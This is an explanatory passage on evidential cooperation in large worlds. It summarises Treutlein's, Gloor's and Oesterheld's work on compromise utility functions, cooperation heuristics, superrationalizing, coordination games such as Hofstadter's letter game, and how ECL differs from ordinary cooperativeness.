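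Agents that can't contact each other still have to choose the same weights. Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution might stand out enough for them to settle on it independently, because it is simple and several lines of argument support it. He searched Google Scholar and found more than ten times as many papers on it as on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but he admits that Nash's fame and his solution coming first may explain the difference. The count is also weak evidence about what other civilisations would choose, because it reflects only what humans publish.

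A small mismatch between the agents' weights might not matter much. Suppose that in the earlier exchange, Alice uses the weight from the Nash solution and Bob uses the one from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. She gets about 11.14 and he gets about 3.93. Sharing a weight would have given her only about 0.002 more without leaving him with less. But Alice and Bob know each other's utility functions and budgets. Two distant agents could agree on the Nash solution and still act very differently because they disagree about who else exists.

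In decision theory, Alice would usually work out what others would do if she took each action, and then choose the best action. Treutlein argues that she can't separate these two steps here. What similar agents will do depends partly on what they conclude about agents like her, and they are trying to answer the same question at the same time. She may have to make some decisions while she is still forming her beliefs, and her commitments may affect what she should expect from others. Max Daniel, commenting on Treutlein's draft, connects this problem to his own doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans. Treutlein replies that people have to form some beliefs about other agents even though nobody has solved the problem.

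Treutlein's equilibrium concept, adapted from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, rules out few outcomes. In a dependency equilibrium, agents share a belief about how everyone's actions are correlated, and each agent takes the best action given what it indicates about the others' actions. Treutlein proves that any plan can be such an equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as acting alone would. If utilities are additively separable and the agents' actions are independent, the only equilibrium is for each agent to act alone. Cooperation is therefore consistent with rational choice if agents believe in the right correlations, but the theory doesn't determine whether they should believe in them.

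The model also assumes a common prior, meaning that all agents start with the same probabilities for how types are distributed and differ only because each then learns its own type. Treutlein considers this unrealistic, at least for humans, and says that dropping it could reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely. With a common prior, if Alice's type thinks Bob's might exist, Bob's type must also think Alice's might exist. Without one, Alice's type might believe that half the universe shares Bob's values, while Bob's type has never considered that anyone might have hers. Bob's type could then do nothing for her values, even if it were as willing to cooperate as she is.

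## Acting on a compromise that nobody can calculate

In principle, people who accept the case for ECL should maximise a compromise utility function that covers everyone who reasons as they do, but nobody can write that function down. In his second CLR post on the subject, Lukas Gloor argues that trying to model it in detail and consult it for every decision would take too much effort and give unreliable answers. He recommends cooperation heuristics, which are simple rules that lead to roughly the same choices.

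### The full calculation and Gloor's substitute

Gloor's ideal reasoner would choose weights that give everyone the same expected gain, perhaps in proportion to each agent's power, and then maximise the weighted sum. Choosing the weights is the hard part, and Gloor tells readers "please don't even try". The reasoner would have to rank the most promising actions for every set of values in every situation that agents might face. Ten sets of values and a hundred kinds of situation would already require a thousand rankings. The reasoner would then pick provisional weights and predict what agents would do with them, allowing for the various ways agents are irrational. If some values got less than their share, the reasoner would have to adjust the weights and predict again, because the new weights would change what agents do.

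His simpler procedure includes only values we can observe on Earth. It gives each value a provisional weight based on how many of its supporters take ECL seriously and how influential they are. In his first CLR post, Gloor defends using Earth as a sample by comparing it to a randomly chosen television channel, which probably resembles at least some of the others.

The next step is to correct for historical accident. Suppose 80% of the people interested in ECL share the values of whoever introduced them to it, but surveys suggest that only 30% of the public shares those values. Gloor would move the weight on those values from 80% towards 30%, because someone with different values could have spread the idea elsewhere. This can overcorrect if people who find ECL convincing tend to have unusual values.

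People should then find out which projects would most advance each set of values, if possible by asking supporters of those values, and look for ways to make the projects less harmful or more useful to everyone else. Finally, each person should look for their comparative advantage, the work they are best placed to do compared with other people interested in ECL. They can compare their talents with those of other people on Earth, though not with those of agents in distant galaxies.

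Gloor also suggests using chance to decide who studies rare values. Suppose 100 people each have 50 hours a year for such study, and a rare set of values deserves 2% of the total. If everyone gives it one hour, nobody learns enough to help. If each person has a 2% chance of spending all 50 hours on it, the expected total is still 100 hours, but on average two people learn the subject properly, though there is a 13% chance that nobody does. This works only if people accept the result. Someone who would ignore an inconvenient draw isn't giving rare values their share, even if they never get such a draw.

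### Rules of thumb

The most modest of Oesterheld's shorter rules is to let others have a resource that is only mildly useful to you but very valuable to them, and to avoid hurting their values for a small gain. If both sides' utilities count equally, maximising the sum means helping whenever the other side gains more than you lose. If you help only when the other side gains at least ten times what you lose, you will rarely help by mistake, even if your estimate of the right weights is poor. But, like agents who give their own utility extra weight, you will pass up some worthwhile exchanges, such as giving up 1 unit so that the other side gains 5.

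Another rule is that cooperators who are evenly divided on an issue should not act on it, because their efforts would cancel out. Rebecca and Christopher needed an agreement before either would redirect a donation, but under this rule Rebecca would give her \$1,000 to Oxfam whatever Christopher did. A donation to either campaign helps one side as much as it hurts the other, so it adds nothing to the weighted sum. The rule fails when the sides are equal in number but have unequal stakes. If a law would benefit 100 people by 1 unit each and harm another 100 by 3 units each, the weighted sum is higher without the law, so the cooperators should oppose it.

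Oesterheld also suggests serving whichever values have the most at stake in a decision. This works when one party's stake outweighs all the others combined, but it fails when one party stands to lose 10 units and twenty others stand to gain 1 each. His advice to benefit many values at once can fail in the opposite way, by favoring a project that gives 1 unit to each of ten parties over one that adds more to the sum by giving 30 units to a single party.

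Gloor therefore warns against calling a project "good" under ECL just because it adds something to the sum. If people keep choosing projects that are merely positive, they may always choose the same familiar ones, and some values could lose more from the compromise than they gain.

### Superrationalizing

Gloor worries most about what he calls superrationalizing, where people think they are following one rule but a different one guides their behaviour. The danger is that the real rule favours the person following it, so agents with other values have no reason to follow it.

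He illustrates this with two imaginary groups. Straightforwardists have priorities most other value systems share, while Complicatedists gain little or nothing from the projects most people favour. Suppose there are 80 Straightforwardists and 20 Complicatedists. Four fifths of each group are in ordinary positions, where a person can produce either 2 units for Straightforwardism or 1 for Complicatedism. The rest are in unusual positions, where a person can produce either 1 unit for Straightforwardism or 4 for Complicatedism. People need to study both sets of values to some extent to tell which position they are in.

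| What people do | Total for Straightforwardism | Total for Complicatedism |
|---|---|---|
| Each group serves its own values | 144 | 32 |
| Everyone does what they are best placed to do | 160 | 80 |
| Everyone works on Straightforwardist projects | 180 | 0 |
| Only Complicatedists do what they are best placed to do | 176 | 16 |

A Straightforwardist's values can end up worse off if she adopts a crude rule, such as working on whatever most people favour, even though the rule favours them. She might expect others to reason as crudely as she does, which would give her values 180. But she accepts the rule only because it suits her, and Complicatedists have no reason to adopt it because they would get nothing from it. If they serve their own values instead, hers get 144, less than the 160 they would have got if everyone had reasoned carefully.

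Complicatedists can make the opposite mistake. They worry that others will overlook their values, so they devote effort to an even more obscure view, Supercomplicatedism, and hope that others will do the same for Complicatedism. But they take this care because their own values are easy to overlook. Straightforwardists don't have that reason, so the Complicatedists' care is poor evidence that Straightforwardists will be careful too.

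Complicatedists can also be too trusting. They might all work on popular projects for the common good and assume that someone better placed will help them in return. Gloor replies that they would be relying on other people to be more diligent than they are. People who gain from the popular projects are unlikely to check whether they could do more good elsewhere if even people who gain nothing from those projects choose them without checking.

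Oesterheld suggests catching this kind of bias by asking whether cooperators with other values would plausibly make the same decision. This check is useful, but people have to apply it to themselves without feedback. Rebecca would notice if Christopher stopped sending receipts, but a distant agent can never complain that someone has neglected its values.

Gloor hopes that people who sincerely try to be impartial will make errors that are as likely to help any given set of values as to hurt it. This may be too optimistic because, as he also notes, people with minority values may be drawn to projects that have high status in the wider community. If many of them share this bias, their errors will add up instead of cancelling out.

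### Why including more values is not always better

Including more sets of values in the compromise brings in more partners, but each partner then has to divide its efforts more ways. Suppose there are $k$ sets of values, each with $m$ supporters, and everyone divides their effort equally among all of them. Each set then receives

$$\frac{km}{k} = m$$

people's worth of effort, however large $k$ is. The gain from cooperating has to come from letting people do what they are best at, or from projects that serve several values at once.

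An agent with unlimited computing power would still do best to include everyone, because it would find every useful exchange. But people need time for each set of values they include. Someone with 100 hours a year who needs an hour to keep up with each set can easily follow three but not three hundred. Gloor therefore recommends cooperating mainly with values one knows well.

For similar reasons, he rejects the argument that people should bet on ECL because so many agents would be involved if it worked. In a comment on the CLR post, Oesterheld replies that the stakes do rise with the number of correlated agents who share one's values. If someone isn't sure whether there are ten such agents or a million, the second possibility should count for more in their decisions.

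Limiting the compromise also carries a risk, because agents may choose limits that suit them. Oesterheld thinks it is safe to leave out agents who never cooperate on the basis of similar reasoning, but he warns that anyone who looks for further exclusions that suit them should expect others to do the same. Gloor's limit seems fairer, because agents elsewhere who followed it would help the values they know well. But it still favours values that many civilisations might think of, such as utilitarianism, over ones that few could guess, such as the customs of a particular people. A utilitarian who likes Gloor's limit should ask whether they would still like it if they held a more obscure view.

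### Shared priorities and comparative advantage

People can cooperate by working on projects that several sides value, even if those projects are nobody's favourite. They can also each do whatever they are best placed to do for someone else's values, even if it does nothing for their own. Gloor tentatively considers shared projects safer, although he thinks exchanges based on comparative advantage can produce particularly large gains.

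Suppose four agents with different values can each do one of three things. Each can produce 10 units for its own values, work on a shared project that gives each of the four 6 units, or produce 30 units for the next agent in a circle and nothing for itself. Each agent gets 24 units if all four work on the shared project, and 30 if each helps the next agent.

Joining the shared project takes less trust than helping the next agent in the circle. An agent who joins the project gives up 4 units and can gain up to 18 from the others, so it should join if doing so makes each of them at least 22 percentage points more likely to join. An agent who helps the next one in the circle gives up 10 units and can gain 30, so the threshold is 33 points. An agent who is wrong about the others still gets 6 units from the shared project, but nothing from the circle.

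A fifth agent that has no use for the shared project would gain nothing if the others all played safe. It depends on someone noticing and taking a rare chance to help it. Variance normalisation would give such chances extra weight, but only an agent that looks for them can take them.

Oesterheld expects ECL to favour widely shared concerns, such as justice, welfare and freedom, over loyalty to a particular group. Resources spent on a shared concern serve many agents, while many group loyalties have about as many opponents as supporters. He concedes that the argument isn't conclusive, because some people may care about shared concerns only after meeting their own needs, and agents with no shared concerns would lose from a shift toward them.

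### Five replies from twenty players

Even agents who agree on the compromise utility function may not know what each of them should do. Oesterheld shows this with a game adapted from one of Hofstadter's. Twenty people who reason alike receive a letter from a trillionaire. If exactly five of them reply, those five get \$1 billion each. Otherwise nobody gets anything. They can't communicate or share the prize.

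If every player's money counts equally, the compromise utility is 5 billion when exactly five people reply and 0 otherwise. Everyone therefore wants five replies, but this doesn't settle who should send them. If all the players reason alike and all decide to reply, or all decide not to, they get nothing. They do better to leave it to chance. If each replies with probability $p$, the chance of exactly five replies is

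$$\binom{20}{5}p^5(1-p)^{15}$$

This is highest when $5/p = 15/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 1/4$. The chance that anyone wins is then about 20%, and each player has about a 5% chance of getting the billion.

Now suppose that each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. If the players all decide before looking that numbers 1 to 5 will reply, they are certain to succeed, and each has a 25% chance of being among the winners. Nobody has a reason to break this plan after seeing their number. Player 12, for example, can't gain by replying, because a sixth reply would win him nothing.

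The players still have to choose the same five numbers without talking. The numbers 1 to 5 stand out more than 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12, for example. Economists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling. If the choice were less obvious, much of the benefit could disappear. For instance, if each player were equally likely to pick the first five numbers or the last five, the chance of exactly five replies would fall to about 25%.

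Distant civilisations have no numbered list, but some of their problems are more forgiving than this game, in which a sixth reply to the letter ruins everything. Suppose a thousand civilisations would all benefit if at least one of them made a discovery that takes a lot of resources, and any that tried would succeed. If each tries with a probability of 0.5%, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one does. On average five would try, and the extra attempts would only waste resources.

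Oesterheld suspects that most people who care about distant places have values that need little of this kind of coordination. But an agent who wants to include everyone's values still has to consider the values that do need it.

### Whether this differs from ordinary cooperativeness

Much of this advice would make sense to someone who had never heard of ECL. Gloor says this about the rule of helping others when it requires little sacrifice. In his first CLR post, he describes the simplest workable version of ECL as all-out ordinary cooperation with values we already know. Oesterheld's recommendations include promoting ordinary cooperation, openness to several moral views, and moral reflection.

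ECL does give people a reason to go further. Those who cooperate in the ordinary way usually want something in return and worry about exploitation. Gloor gives the example of an adviser who could steer people towards her own priorities, or put real effort into finding out what would be best for a wide range of values. Under ECL, she should make that effort even if nobody she advises will ever help her.

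Oesterheld gives a more precise example. Two players are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An outsider who cares about neither player would ordinarily have no reason to intervene. But if both players' values are common among the agents she cooperates with, she should care about the sum of their payoffs. That sum is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so she should be willing to spend something to persuade either player to cooperate.

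If one of the players accepts ECL, he should also care about the sum. In a single round, he should cooperate whatever the other player does, since this always raises the sum by 1. But if they play repeatedly, unconditional cooperation would encourage the other player to defect every time, and the sum would stay at 3 instead of reaching 4. He may therefore need to punish defection sometimes, as ordinary players do, though Oesterheld leaves open how often.

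ECL can also recommend less kindness than ordinary morality. Because it is a bargain, it gives no weight to those who don't reason in the required way, such as young children and animals, unless other cooperators care about them. It would also give a billionaire's values far more weight than a beggar's if both took part. Oesterheld says that he and most other people intrinsically care about those it leaves out.

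Oesterheld argues that our ignorance of distant values is no reason to serve only our own, because we don't know how common our own values are either. Someone who grew up on a planet where everyone shared their values might reasonably give other values little weight, but people on Earth can see that other values are often about as common as their own.

He also recommends actions that don't require knowing what others want, such as making sure that better-informed successors, including future AI systems, will cooperate in this way. This recommendation is probably the clearest departure from ordinary cooperativeness, but it depends most heavily on the theory being right.

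Gloor is not convinced that ECL has strong practical implications, and he presents his procedure as an exercise in what would follow if it did. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on the subject, ECL is not currently one of the group's research priorities.
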